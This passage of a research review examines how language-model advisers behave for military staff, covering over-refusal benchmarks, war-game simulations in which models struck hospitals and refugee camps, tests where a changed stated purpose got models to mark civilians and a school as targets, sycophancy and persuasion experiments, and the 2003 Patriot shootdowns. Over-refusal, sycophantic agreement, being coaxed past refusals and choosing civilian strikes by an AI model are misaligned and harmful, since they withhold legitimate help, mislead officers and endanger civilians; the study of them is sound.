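Explanations help an operator tell a correct refusal from an over-refusal. o3-mini typically refused without explaining why. A refusal that names the rule behind it gives the operator a reason to stop, or a specific point to dispute with a legal adviser.

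The high refusal rates partly reflect how obviously unlawful the prompts were. One asked whether guards may flog prisoners to deter others, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet said no and explained why. The study counts this as a refusal, but it also answers the question correctly. Models did less well when a prompt combined an unlawful aim with a technical task. When asked to write code for an attack on hospitals, they objected, but some still supplied part of the program.

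An officer's real mistakes would probably be less blatant, such as misjudging whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. ARMOR 2025's multiple-choice questions come closer to such cases. Johns and colleagues report average accuracy ranging from 81.1% for Mistral 7B to 95.4% for Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o. The models were better at identifying facts, such as signs of hostile intent, than at weighing competing duties. Even the stronger models scored lower on the treatment of detainees and on moral reasoning.

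These scores measure whether a model can recognise the rule when it sees three options, not whether it would object to an order that breaks the rule. The drug-name experiment gives good reason to distinguish the two. The format also helps the model, because each question makes clear that a rule applies, whereas a request to draft an order may contain no such cue.

### Choosing targets without a direct request

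*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) examines what models choose when nobody asks for anything unlawful. In each of 90 simulated crises, one model played six countries for 14 turns. Each country chose three actions per turn from a list of 30, five of which were strikes on civilian sites, including a hospital and a refugee camp.

LLaMA 3.1 ordered at least one strike on a civilian site in 66.7% of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini 2.5 in 16.7%. They averaged 3.47, 1.50 and 0.90 such strikes per simulation, respectively. Each simulation allowed 252 choices, so even LLaMA struck civilian sites with only about 1.4% of them, compared with about 17% if it had chosen at random. The models avoided these options most of the time, but with so many choices, even LLaMA's low rate led to at least one breach in most of its simulations.

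Harm also grew as the crises went on. Drinkall used three historical strikes to estimate the civilian deaths from hitting each civilian or dual-use target (one with both military and civilian functions, such as a power station). The average estimate per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Researchers could not have found this increase by asking each question in a new conversation. The estimates are too rough to predict casualties, but the average rose for all three models.

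GPT-4o was tested in both this study and the one by Mavi and colleagues, where it refused nearly 99% of openly unlawful requests. The contrast suggests that a model's refusal of bad requests is a poor guide to what it will propose by itself. However, Drinkall's set-up may exaggerate the danger, because half of the available actions were attacks and listing a hospital as an option could imply that it was acceptable. The study also didn't include human players, who might have struck civilian sites too.

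Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) gave models a narrower task, closer to what a military targeting team might delegate to software. The models marked targets in drone images, most of them computer-generated, and in real satellite images of Minab, Iran, where a school stands beside a military complex. In a longer exercise, the models reported whether people were visible and were then shown the results of the strikes that followed. The test covered 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026).

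*AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026) reports that about half of the models tested identified targets immediately, and almost all did so when the testers gave a different purpose. No filter blocked any request. In drone images, models often marked civilians, ambulances and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated. Many also marked a school. In a longer exercise, most models continued after seeing casualties.

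Identifying a target is not unlawful in itself, and a staff officer may legitimately ask a model to do it. A refusal that Vals AI would welcome could therefore be an over-refusal in a military headquarters. Marking an ambulance or a surrendering soldier as a target is a failure whoever the user is. Vals AI did not measure the models' accuracy, their compliance with the law of armed conflict or their performance in real US military work, so its results can't give an error rate for an operational system.

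The stated purpose of a request can affect whether a model refuses, which is troubling because the model usually can't check whether that purpose is true. In Jordan's comparison of paired requests, saying who would benefit made almost no difference to refusals, but in the Vals AI test, changing the stated purpose eliminated most refusals. Developers can't assume that a model will ignore a false explanation just because it ignores an honest one.

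It was also easier to get targets marked than to get answers to the veterans' written questions. Every public model left at least a third of those questions unanswered. The two tests used different models and tasks. Still, models probably treat a question about weapons as more dangerous than a request to mark points on an image, even though marking points can lead more directly to a strike.

### Whether refusing more means complying less

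Whether a model that refuses many legitimate requests is also safer with bad ones can be settled only by tests that measure both, and the results vary. On RefusalBench, Kimi K2.6 refused nearly all the benign prompts and Grok 4.20 refused hardly any, but Kimi's refusal rate on the dual-use prompts was only 13.6 percentage points higher than Grok's.

Chen and colleagues found that after the training that taught GPT-4o mini to reject all 100 illogical requests about cancer drugs, it carried out only 15 of 20 valid ones, and Llama 3 8B carried out 12. The researchers describe this as a successful balance, which seems generous given how many valid requests the models refused. The models always explained that the request might be unrealistic, so a user could have corrected them. With only 20 requests, the true rates could be considerably better or worse.

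Mavi and colleagues found that over-refusal and over-compliance can be reduced together. With their safety prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 94.4% of benign prompts, up from 65.5%, while still refusing at least 98.4% of unlawful ones. An earlier over-refusal test, OR-Bench, found that general instructions to be safe and helpful made models reject more harmless prompts as well as more harmful ones. Mavi and colleagues credit their better result to their prompt's focus on a narrow area of law. This explanation is plausible, though they report the benign figures for only one model. Gupta and Tanwisuth's system prompts told models how cautious to be and mostly moved the threshold, whereas a list of lawful and unlawful acts gives a model a basis for telling the two apart.

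Reducing sycophancy involves a similar trade-off, because a model that never changes its answer can't accept a correction. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) proposes separately measuring how often a model abandons an initially correct answer after an objection that contains no new information, and how often it corrects an initially wrong one when given relevant evidence. According to the paper, training a model to resist such objections can also make it less likely to correct itself. An officer needs a model that can do both, since the model may be working from an old map and the officer may have just seen the ground.

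## Experiments with people who take advice from language models

The harm from a model's refusals and false agreements depends on what people do next, so counting them isn't enough to measure it. Experimenters can measure part of this response by showing people a model's replies, controlling which ones are refusals or errors, and recording how they rate the replies or whether they follow them. Most participants so far have been students or people paid to take part online, with little at stake.

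### Refusals and false answers

Nahar and colleagues showed 599 adults in the United States 18 questions each, on subjects such as health, law and finance. The replies appeared on the screen as if an AI system were typing them, but the researchers had prepared them all in advance. One group saw no refusals. The other four groups saw two or four refusals, either with or without a reason. In every group, half of the remaining answers were true and half were false. Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply, and the accuracy of each answer, on five-point scales.

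People were most satisfied with true answers and least satisfied with refusals. They weren't entirely fooled by the false answers, which they rated about 0.8 points less accurate than the true ones, but they still preferred a false answer to a refusal. True and false answers together scored about 1.9 points higher for satisfaction than refusals.

Giving a reason clearly helped only when refusals were rare. Among people who saw two refusals, a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. Among those who saw four, the increase from 1.24 to 1.41 could be due to chance. The system said either that it had not found enough relevant information or that the information conflicted. Perhaps these reasons became less satisfying with repetition. Both are grounds for abstention, and the system never cited a policy. An officer might take a policy refusal worse, because it implies that the model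 could answer but won't. Nahar and colleagues cite earlier work by Pasch in which users rated ethics-based refusals substantially lower.

At the end, participants rated how competent, trustworthy and useful the whole system was, and whether they would use it again. Although participants disliked each refusal, the average rating did not differ significantly among the five groups. This surprising result is some evidence against the prediction that over-refusals lead to disuse. But every system in the experiment was wrong half the time when it answered, so participants often lost nothing useful when it refused. People who had come to depend on an accurate model might react more strongly.

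People with a high need for closure (a strong preference for definite answers over uncertainty) were an exception. They rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the ones that did. They also distinguished less sharply between true and false answers. If the same holds among staff officers, those most eager to replace a model that refuses may be the least able to spot bad answers from its replacement.

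Theory and the alarm studies suggested opposite effects of refusals on how reliable a model's other answers seem. Nahar and colleagues found neither effect. Participants rated the refusing systems' answers about as accurate as those of the system that never refused. The researchers conclude that users don't automatically recognise caution as discernment. But these systems weren't discerning, because half the answers they gave were still false. Users might rate a model's answers as more accurate if it refused mainly when it would have been wrong.

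### What people do after a refusal

No experiment seems to have counted how often people reword a refused request, switch to another tool or give up. Nahar and colleagues' participants could do none of these because the replies were fixed. The researchers call for work on how refusals affect later behaviour and whether people finish their tasks.

The nearest evidence is qualitative. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) examines refusals in conversations about mental health. Many users reported that the model had misread their intent as risky, which left them feeling frustrated, insulted or watched. One had been talking about how alcohol affects people as they age, and the model treated this as a request for medical advice. Users wanted a chance to clarify what they meant. An officer would probably want the same, but clarifying may not work, since models in the cyber defence competition refused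 students more often when the students said they were authorised.

The satisfaction ratings are indirect evidence about whether people switch tools after a refusal. If officers also prefer a doubtful answer to none, refusals could push them towards whichever tool answers, even if it is less accurate. Nahar and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI persona made up answers to 52% of the questions it had no basis for answering, and users accepted the false answer in more than half of those cases. But a rating on a five-point scale is weak evidence of what somebody would do with two minutes left. A better experiment would give people a live model and a deadline, insert refusals at random and log what each person did next.

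### Advisers that are always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn to discount a bad adviser. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and said how confident they were. One question was whether a billiard ball is rougher than the Earth would be at the same size. In the first two experiments, participants got about half right.

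Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could. Over the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it disagreed with the participant. Only some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation.

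The table shows how many people took the model's side in the fifth conversation, according to its record in the first four.

| Experiment | Participant's view beforehand | Correct answers shown | Model always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
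| 3 | Confident and correct | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | Confident, but not always correct | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

In the third experiment, the model argued for the wrong answer to a final question that participants had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. With feedback, only 21% followed a model that had been wrong four times in a row, compared with 67% who followed one that had been right four times. Without feedback, the model's record made no significant difference, and nearly half of the participants talking to a model that had been wrong every time gave up their correct answer.

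The figures for the third experiment count only people who were led into an error. Feedback therefore seems to have done harm as well as good. A model with a good record misled 67% of people who had seen that record confirmed, but only 38% of those who hadn't. An officer who has checked a model's figures for a month and found them all correct has good reason to trust it, but may also be more likely to be misled by its next mistake.

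People who were unsure fared worse. In the first experiment, 61% of them sided with a model they had just seen fail four times, although about 40% of people that unsure would have switched by chance. They rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at 2.5 on a seven-point scale. This fits Lee and See's point that trust doesn't always determine behaviour, since people followed advice from a source they said they distrusted.

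Participants also trusted the model before it had built a good record. In the fourth experiment, 83% of people whom the model contradicted in the first conversation sided with it, compared with 50% when the adviser was another participant. A run of correct advice raised the model's figure only slightly, if at all. Staff who receive a new model will probably rely on it from the start and cut back only when they discover errors.

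### When outcomes come late or never

The officer may rarely discover an error. Jones and colleagues point out that feedback outside the laboratory is often delayed, hard to interpret or missing. A safety margin that is too small won't cause casualties every time, so an officer who uses a wrong figure and loses nobody may count it as a success. If troops are hurt, the cause could be the figure, the weapon or a wrongly reported position. By the time investigators find the cause, the officer may have moved to another post.

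The officer sees each refusal immediately, without having to investigate. After six months, the officer could remember the model's refusals in detail but almost none of the times it agreed with something false. Such an officer might well prefer a model that rarely refuses and readily agrees, if asked to choose between two.

People can sometimes sense that advice is wrong without being told, but mainly when they already know the subject. This ability therefore mainly protects the officers who least need advice. Jones and colleagues pooled conversations in which the model's record could not have affected the result. For people who were 50% confident in their original answer, the model was about equally persuasive whether it argued for the truth or for a falsehood. For people who were 90% confident, it was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when it argued for the truth.

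A headquarters could create its own feedback by running exercises with known answers and showing staff where the model's advice had misled them. In the experiments, four rounds were enough to change behaviour. The benefit would depend on whether the model's mistakes in the exercises resembled those it makes in real work.

The model contradicted the participant in every conversation that the table counts, so these experiments don't measure sycophancy. A sycophantic model misleads people by agreeing with them, so no disagreement prompts them to reconsider. The models were also trying to persuade, and participants earned nothing for correct answers, so the 48% is a poor estimate of how often an officer would accept an accidental error. The effect of withholding feedback is clear, though. The researchers found it by comparing two experiments, then confirmed it by randomly assigning whether people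 received feedback.

### The persuasive effect of explanation

In their third experiment, Jones and colleagues tested whether conversations persuaded people more than a single line naming the supposedly correct answer. The line persuaded 17% of people to abandon a confident, correct answer, while conversations persuaded 42%. Older decision aids mostly gave a signal or a bare recommendation, so experiments on automation bias that used them may understate how far a language model's wrong advice can lead people.

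*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar result. People relied on an AI's predictions more often when a language model had written an explanation, but much of the increase came on trials where the prediction was wrong, and overall accuracy did not improve. People who saw only the prediction were best at following it when it was right and ignoring it when it was wrong. This analysis was exploratory and needs repeating, but it suggests that asking a model to justify a figure may make the figure more convincing without helping the officer to check it.

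Flattery may add to the effect. The model's odds of success were about two and a half times as high when its first message flattered the participant, after Jones and colleagues adjusted for how the participant had opened the conversation. They didn't assign flattery at random, so other differences between the conversations could explain this. Participants who rated themselves more expert in a subject were no better at resisting false arguments about it. However, only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so the result is little evidence about professionals such as those who calculate blast distances.

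### Two views of sycophancy

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied personal conflicts in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute from an online forum, where the top-rated comment said the writer was in the wrong. They then read an AI model's reply, which either supported the writer or agreed with the comment. On a seven-point scale, those who read the supportive reply rated themselves about two points more in the right than the other group did, and were 1.45 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

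Another 800 people then discussed a conflict from their own lives with a live model. The differences were smaller, at about one point for being in the right and half a point for repair. In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic model's replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted it 6% to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Some described it as objective or fair.

Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reached a much more reassuring conclusion. They gave 1,510 people ten decisions each, drawn from a set of 30 that included investing money, estimating a tax bill and sharing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either made their choice directly or first talked to one of two chatbots for a few minutes. The ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as commercial models, and was 29 percentage points more likely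 to mention an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. The researchers told the other chatbot to help participants feel confident in their leaning, which raised that difference to 59 points.

The ordinary chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. If sycophancy had driven the choices, people would have moved further in the direction they already favoured. On questions with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot also reduced the average error by 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic chatbot had no significant effect on how far apart the choices were. Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that sycophancy does influence people, but that the useful information in ordinary AI advice generally outweighs it. In their survey of 249 researchers, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would push people's choices further apart.

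Much of the disagreement comes from what each team compared. In their live experiment, Cheng and colleagues compared a supportive model with one told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The two models led people to different judgments. But because no group worked without AI, and nobody had established who was at fault in the real conflicts, the experiment can't show whether people would have judged better alone. Conlon and Schwardmann make a similar point about the missing comparison.

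*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports another experiment, which compared a sycophantic model with a neutral one in a test on 1,099 people. After one conversation, the sycophantic model had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues measured slightly different outcomes, but the result suggests that the disapproving model in their experiment produced a good part of the effect they found.

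The tasks also differed. A chatbot given one side of a quarrel has few facts to add, so it can do little except support the user or object. With a tax question, a chatbot that has the rates can work out the bill, and may correct the user even while being agreeable. People also have more reason to defend their own conduct than their guess about a tax bill. Conlon and Schwardmann expect sycophancy to do more harm where a decision involves someone's identity or self-image.

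The results on what users prefer are easier to reconcile, because people apparently like some agreement, at least on personal matters, without wanting ever more of it. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred support to disapproval. Conlon and Schwardmann compared two agreeable chatbots, and people rated the more sycophantic one less useful and enjoyable, but by less than a tenth of a point on five-point scales. In the study with the neutral model, 500 people tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging models for personal advice, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, often because they felt it understood them best or was easiest to talk to.

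The officer's question about a safe distance has a correct answer, so Conlon and Schwardmann's objective tasks are the closer match. On these tasks, the more sycophantic chatbot reduced errors less than the ordinary one did, though the difference was not always significant, and it raised people's certainty more. Participants also told the chatbot only which way they were leaning, whereas the officer's question included a false fact about the safety margin. An average over 30 tasks could hide a serious failure on that kind of request.

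Unlike someone who is only estimating a distance, an officer who has already briefed a plan to a commander may also have their self-image at stake, and may welcome a model's agreement for the same reasons as a person who has quarrelled with a friend.

### Advice under time pressure

The value of a language model can depend on when people have access to it. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people a set of documents that varied in relevance and trustworthiness, and asked them for a written decision with reasons. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes, and could use a chatbot during the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it.

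With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better-argued decisions than those who began alone. With 30 minutes, people who began alone did better. They also remembered more of the documents. People assessed their own thinking almost identically across the groups, so they would have been poor judges of which arrangement suited them.

An officer who asks at once, is refused, and doesn't find a wording that works until near the deadline is in much the same position as someone given late access in Zhi and colleagues' experiment. In the 10-minute task, people with late access did worse than those who had the chatbot from the start, so a late answer may undo little of the harm from the refusal. With more time, an early refusal might help by making the officer read the documents first. However, the experiment did not include refusals, and its participants lost no time arguing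 with the chatbot.

Time pressure also seems to make people stick with whichever view came first. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) summarises two earlier experiments. Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI prediction at the start, and those with more time were better at moving away from it when it was wrong. Cao and colleagues asked people to decide before they saw the AI's recommendation, and those with more time were more willing to change their minds. This complicates the advice to ask a model a question before revealing one's own view. Asking first keeps the model's answer independent of the officer's view, but a hurried officer may then hold on to that answer even if it is wrong.

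Higher stakes don't necessarily make people more careful with AI advice. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake deferred more often to an AI's wrong recommendations, although this was only a trend. People who took longer to decide rejected more of the wrong advice, but also more of the good advice. The experiment didn't show that the extra time caused either result, since people who already doubted the AI may have taken longer.

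Most of these participants had no special training. Mastrianni and colleagues provide rare evidence from professionals. They tested 35 surgeons, physicians and other clinicians from six health organisations on 12 simulated cases of injured children. The clinicians had limited time to decide whether each patient needed a life-saving intervention, such as a blood transfusion. They had no AI support for some cases, a display that organised the patient's information for others, and the same display with a recommendation for the rest. The researchers simulated the AI so they could control when its recommendations were wrong.

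Clinicians made correct decisions more often when they saw both the information and the recommendation than when they had no support, even though some recommendations were wrong. The information alone did not significantly improve their decisions, but the results with and without the recommendation did not differ significantly either, so the experiment doesn't show that the recommendation caused the improvement. Neither version slowed the clinicians down. Some liked using the recommendation to check their own decision, while others thought it lacked nuance and could bias them.

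The recommendation appeared only at the end of each case, when many clinicians had already formed a view, so it often worked as a second opinion. An officer could use a language model in the same way. But the simulated system gave its recommendation without access to the clinician's conclusion, whereas an officer who asks a model to check a decision usually begins by stating the decision.

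## Case record: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Unlike most experiments, accident records show how people treat automation when lives depend on it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews using the Patriot air defence system shot down two aircraft from their own side, killing three people. Patriot contained no language model, but before the second shootdown, commanders had lost some trust in the system and improvised a way to restrain it. According to one well-informed account, this precaution helped to cause that shootdown.

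### Automatic and semi-automatic fire

Patriot is a US Army system of radars, missile launchers and control stations. A battery operates one radar and its launchers, and several batteries report to a battalion headquarters. The computer tracks and classifies objects in the air. It can't fire in semi-automatic mode until a person authorises it, but in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. In either mode, the crew can abort a missile in flight.

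John Hawley, an Army psychologist who has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space (*Patriot Wars*, 2017). Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in more cluttered airspace, where a computer is more likely to mistake one object for another. When Patriot was introduced in 1984, the Army's guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode.

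That changed with the Gulf War of 1991, when crews used automatic mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to take part in each step. Some scientists disputed how well Patriot had worked, but the Army regarded it as a success and came to rely on automatic mode despite reports of close calls with friendly aircraft.

In 2003, Patriot's main job was again to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and that none caused damage. The crews therefore had a good reason to let the computer fire. But according to Hawley, automatic mode was nearly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence the computer's decisions.

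### The Tornado

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes the first shootdown. Early on 23 March, local time, a Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. Coalition aircraft carried an IFF ("identification friend or foe") device, which answers a radio signal with a code. Ground staff had checked the Tornado's device before the flight, but it developed a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show.

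As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming directly towards them. They sent an IFF signal and got no reply. Their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they had about a minute to decide. They fired, and their missile killed the pilot and navigator.

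Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the decision time at less than ten seconds. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for taking account of operators when it designs equipment.) The two figures may be measured from different events. The difference matters because a crew might be able to consult somebody by radio in a minute but could do little more than read the display in ten seconds.

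The crew had reasons to believe the symbol. The Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had poor information about the surrounding air traffic. If the symbol was right, they could also have been killed if they hesitated. The British inquiry found that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it changed course if the crew had waited, but they had no way of knowing that.

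The missing IFF reply was weak evidence because, as with the rifle-mounted device in the Canadian experiments, either an enemy or a friend with broken equipment could fail to reply. But Patriot's computer counted it as one sign of a hostile missile. The other criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just the ones Iraq was known to have.

The inquiry listed further factors, including flight-route planning and misleading instructions for aircrew. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The Ministry's account doesn't give the battery's firing mode, though it describes the crew as deciding to launch.

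### The F-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode and keep tracking targets, but it couldn't fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Hawley writes that commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before the system fired. Semi-automatic mode already required a person's permission to fire, but it didn't automate enough of the work for engaging ballistic missiles. Standby was a reasonable workaround for commanders who still needed the speed of automatic mode but no longer fully trusted the system to decide when to fire.

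Automatic mode also changed the effect of an ordinary order to ready a launcher. In semi-automatic mode, the order only prepares the launcher, because a person still has to authorise fire. If the system is in automatic mode and has already classified a track as a hostile missile, only standby prevents a launch, so ending standby has the same effect as an order to fire.

On 2 April, two US Navy F-18s were returning to their aircraft carrier from central Iraq when a ballistic missile track appeared on Patriot screens. By Hawley's account, the track was false and came from electromagnetic interference between radars. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. Hawley says the director either didn't know about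 the automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. The interceptor had no ballistic missile to find, so its seeker locked on to one of the F-18s, and the interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

US Central Command gave a different account. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command said in its summary that two batteries and the command centre had all mistaken the aircraft itself for a missile, and that the centre had ordered the launch of two missiles. If the centre did intend to fire, the case mainly shows misplaced trust rather than a failed precaution.

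A local television investigation supports Hawley on the order. Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, reports that an officer told the battery to bring its launchers up to operate, which "cocked the gun" for an automatic launch. The crew could have pressed a tab to see whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked. Riggs had travelled with the battery earlier in the war but left before these events and relied on unnamed sources for them. The battalion's data recorders weren't working, so investigators couldn't replay what the screens had shown. Hawley's account is the best informed of the three because Hawley's team read documents from the official inquiries, but the public record doesn't settle the matter.

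The crew's experience with earlier false tracks may have given them more reason to believe the one on 2 April. Before the invasion, Riggs repeatedly saw false missiles appear on the battalion's screens. Once, an employee of the manufacturer, Raytheon, burst in shouting at soldiers not to shoot, and they said afterwards that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. They had been trying to learn how a false track differed from a real one. According to Riggs's sources, the track on 2 April looked unlike any false one they had seen. Several batteries seemed to be tracking it, and its predicted point of impact was the battery's own position.

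Central Command also found that matching reports from the two batteries made everyone more confident. Agreement between radars is good evidence if their errors are independent, but Postol explains in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* how two similar radars following the same aircraft could together generate a false missile track. If that happened here, the second radar helped cause the error it then seemed to confirm. This is a more extreme case of the problem in the theory section, where an operator and a model both rely on the same faulty report.

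Another battery, about 100 miles to the south, avoided the same mistake. Riggs's sources say that the second F-18's symbol also changed to a missile on that battery's screen, and that the battery's officers had orders to launch. They were further away, so they had time to examine the flight data, and they held their fire.

### Restrictions after the F-18

The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, then barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because there is often too little time to get permission before a ballistic missile lands. No more missiles came, so the restriction did no harm. The restriction resembles disuse, but a higher command imposed it on every battery, whether or not its crew still trusted the system.

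In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley writes that putting launchers on standby had become standard practice in some units, but "was not a good solution". The Army later replaced this improvised precaution with Weapon Safe, a feature that requires an operator to consent explicitly before the system engages a target. This lets commanders keep launchers ready and still take a second look before deciding to fire.

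### Two shootdowns in 11 engagements

American Patriot units fired in 11 engagements, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Hawley therefore gives a friendly-fire rate of 18%. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, counts three incidents in 12 engagements, or 25%, by adding an American F-16 whose pilot fired on a Patriot battery after the battery's radar locked on to the aircraft. The battery didn't fire, and nobody died.

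Either percentage is a poor estimate of how error-prone the system was. With one fewer shootdown, the rate would have been one in ten instead of two in 11. If the 11 engagements were independent trials with the same chance of error, a standard 95% interval for the true error rate would run from about 2% to 52%. They weren't independent, because the crews shared software, training and commanders.

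The choice of denominator matters just as much. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights, so Patriot shot down roughly one coalition aircraft for every 20,000 flights. A pilot would be interested in that rate, and a commander in the 18% of Patriot's engagements that were mistakes. Neither figure includes the occasions when the computer misclassified an aircraft and the crew held fire.

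The numbers also can't show whether standby made friendly aircraft safer. One shootdown came before the precaution and one after it. Standby may have prevented other launches in between, but there would be little evidence of that, especially when the recorders are broken. The F-18 case shows how the precaution could fail, but it doesn't show that commanders would have done better without it.

### Where investigators put the fault

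An Army board of inquiry decided that the tactical director had enough evidence at the time to abort the missile after launch, and recommended a formal reprimand for not doing so. Hawley calls this an obvious case of hindsight bias and doubts that the launch crew even knew they had engaged an F-18. Central Command later decided that no disciplinary action was warranted. A reprimand would not have changed the design, in which the same order could mean "prepare" or "fire".

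The Army's inquiry blamed the crews' training as well as the director. Hawley quotes it as criticising training that emphasised "rote drills" over judgement, and as concluding that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard. Hawley's own explanation has two stages. Designers first automated whatever they could and left people to handle the rest, without checking that people could do it. Crews then trusted the result too much, which is the automation bias seen in experiments. Tests had revealed that the computer misclassified some targets, but operators' training and procedures didn't cover this. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

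Hawley had warned the Army about these problems in an unpublished paper in 1992. An officer on the investigating team later said that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. This makes Hawley's explanation more credible, although it also gives Hawley a stake in it. Uncritical trust explains the Tornado shootdown better than the F-18 shootdown. By the time of the F-18 shootdown, commanders were sceptical enough to disable automatic firing, but the director still lacked an accurate picture of the system's state, which better training might have supplied.

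The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in earlier exercises. Air defence systems didn't share enough information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". And Patriot's largely automatic way of operating suited a heavy missile attack better than a war in which friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. This is the base-rate problem again. If the computer had misclassified one flight in 5,000 as a missile, it would have reported about eight false missiles, nearly as many as the nine real ones.

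The board recommended more operator control. The F-18 case complicates that advice, because standby had already given people more control, but the director misunderstood it. Hawley argues that people are very bad at watching an automated system for long periods and stepping in at the right moment. In a 2006 test of updated software, errors like those in Iraq were still too frequent, although poor training beforehand may have contributed. More control would probably help only if operators also had the time and knowledge to use it.

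Ding examines an earlier stage, when the Army buys its software. Under the usual "waterfall" method, the military sets its requirements at the start, and a contractor then designs, builds and tests the system in sequence. Soldiers have little say until the system is nearly finished, when changes are expensive. Ding argues that this method leads to accidents in three ways: it produces confusing displays, developers miss hazards they would have found if they had understood how soldiers would use the system, and known hazards go unfixed.

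A Patriot failure in 1991 shows how a developer's assumption about users can be fatal. The system didn't intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, because a timing error in the software grew worse the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they hadn't prioritized it because they didn't expect crews to go so long without restarting the computer.

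Ding's explanation also suggests why nobody had fixed the IFF problems that training exercises kept exposing, a question that had puzzled the Defense Science Board. Ding adds that testers discovered before the war that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, and that the Army neither corrected the fault nor covered it in training. In Ding's view, more experienced operators couldn't have reduced the risk much, because they would still have had very little time and information. The battery that held its fire fits this argument, because it had more time.

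The weakness of Ding's argument is that it compares three accidents (the Patriot shootdowns and two involving the warships Vincennes and McCain) with only one success. The waterfall method was typical of American military software, so it would turn up behind most accidents whether or not it caused them. The success was a flight-planning tool that the Air Force developed with frequent feedback from users. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, its developers dealt with an outage within 12 hours. That operation lasted 17 days, and a mistake in a flight plan is easier to reverse than a missile launch. Ding acknowledges that continuous updating may not suit the highest-stakes systems, such as nuclear command. Ding also accepts that the false tracks fit a rival theory, in which complex, fast-moving systems inevitably produce unforeseeable accidents.

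These explanations overlap more than they conflict. For the Tornado, a working IFF device or narrower criteria would probably have prevented the shootdown, however much the crew trusted the system. For the F-18, if Hawley's account of the order is right, the most convincing explanation for the launch is that automatic mode had no consent step. Weapon Safe later added that step, but the step's absence in 2003 doesn't prove that a different way of buying software would have added it in time.

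### What carries over to language models

Patriot misclassified aircraft. It didn't refuse requests or shift its classifications towards what the crew believed, so the shootdowns aren't evidence of how operators respond to refusals or flattery. The mistake made by the crew that shot down the Tornado is most like acting on a model's confident but wrong answer. But a staff officer who asks a model about a blast radius can usually ask a follow-up question, whereas the Patriot crew had only a symbol and a few pieces of data about the track.

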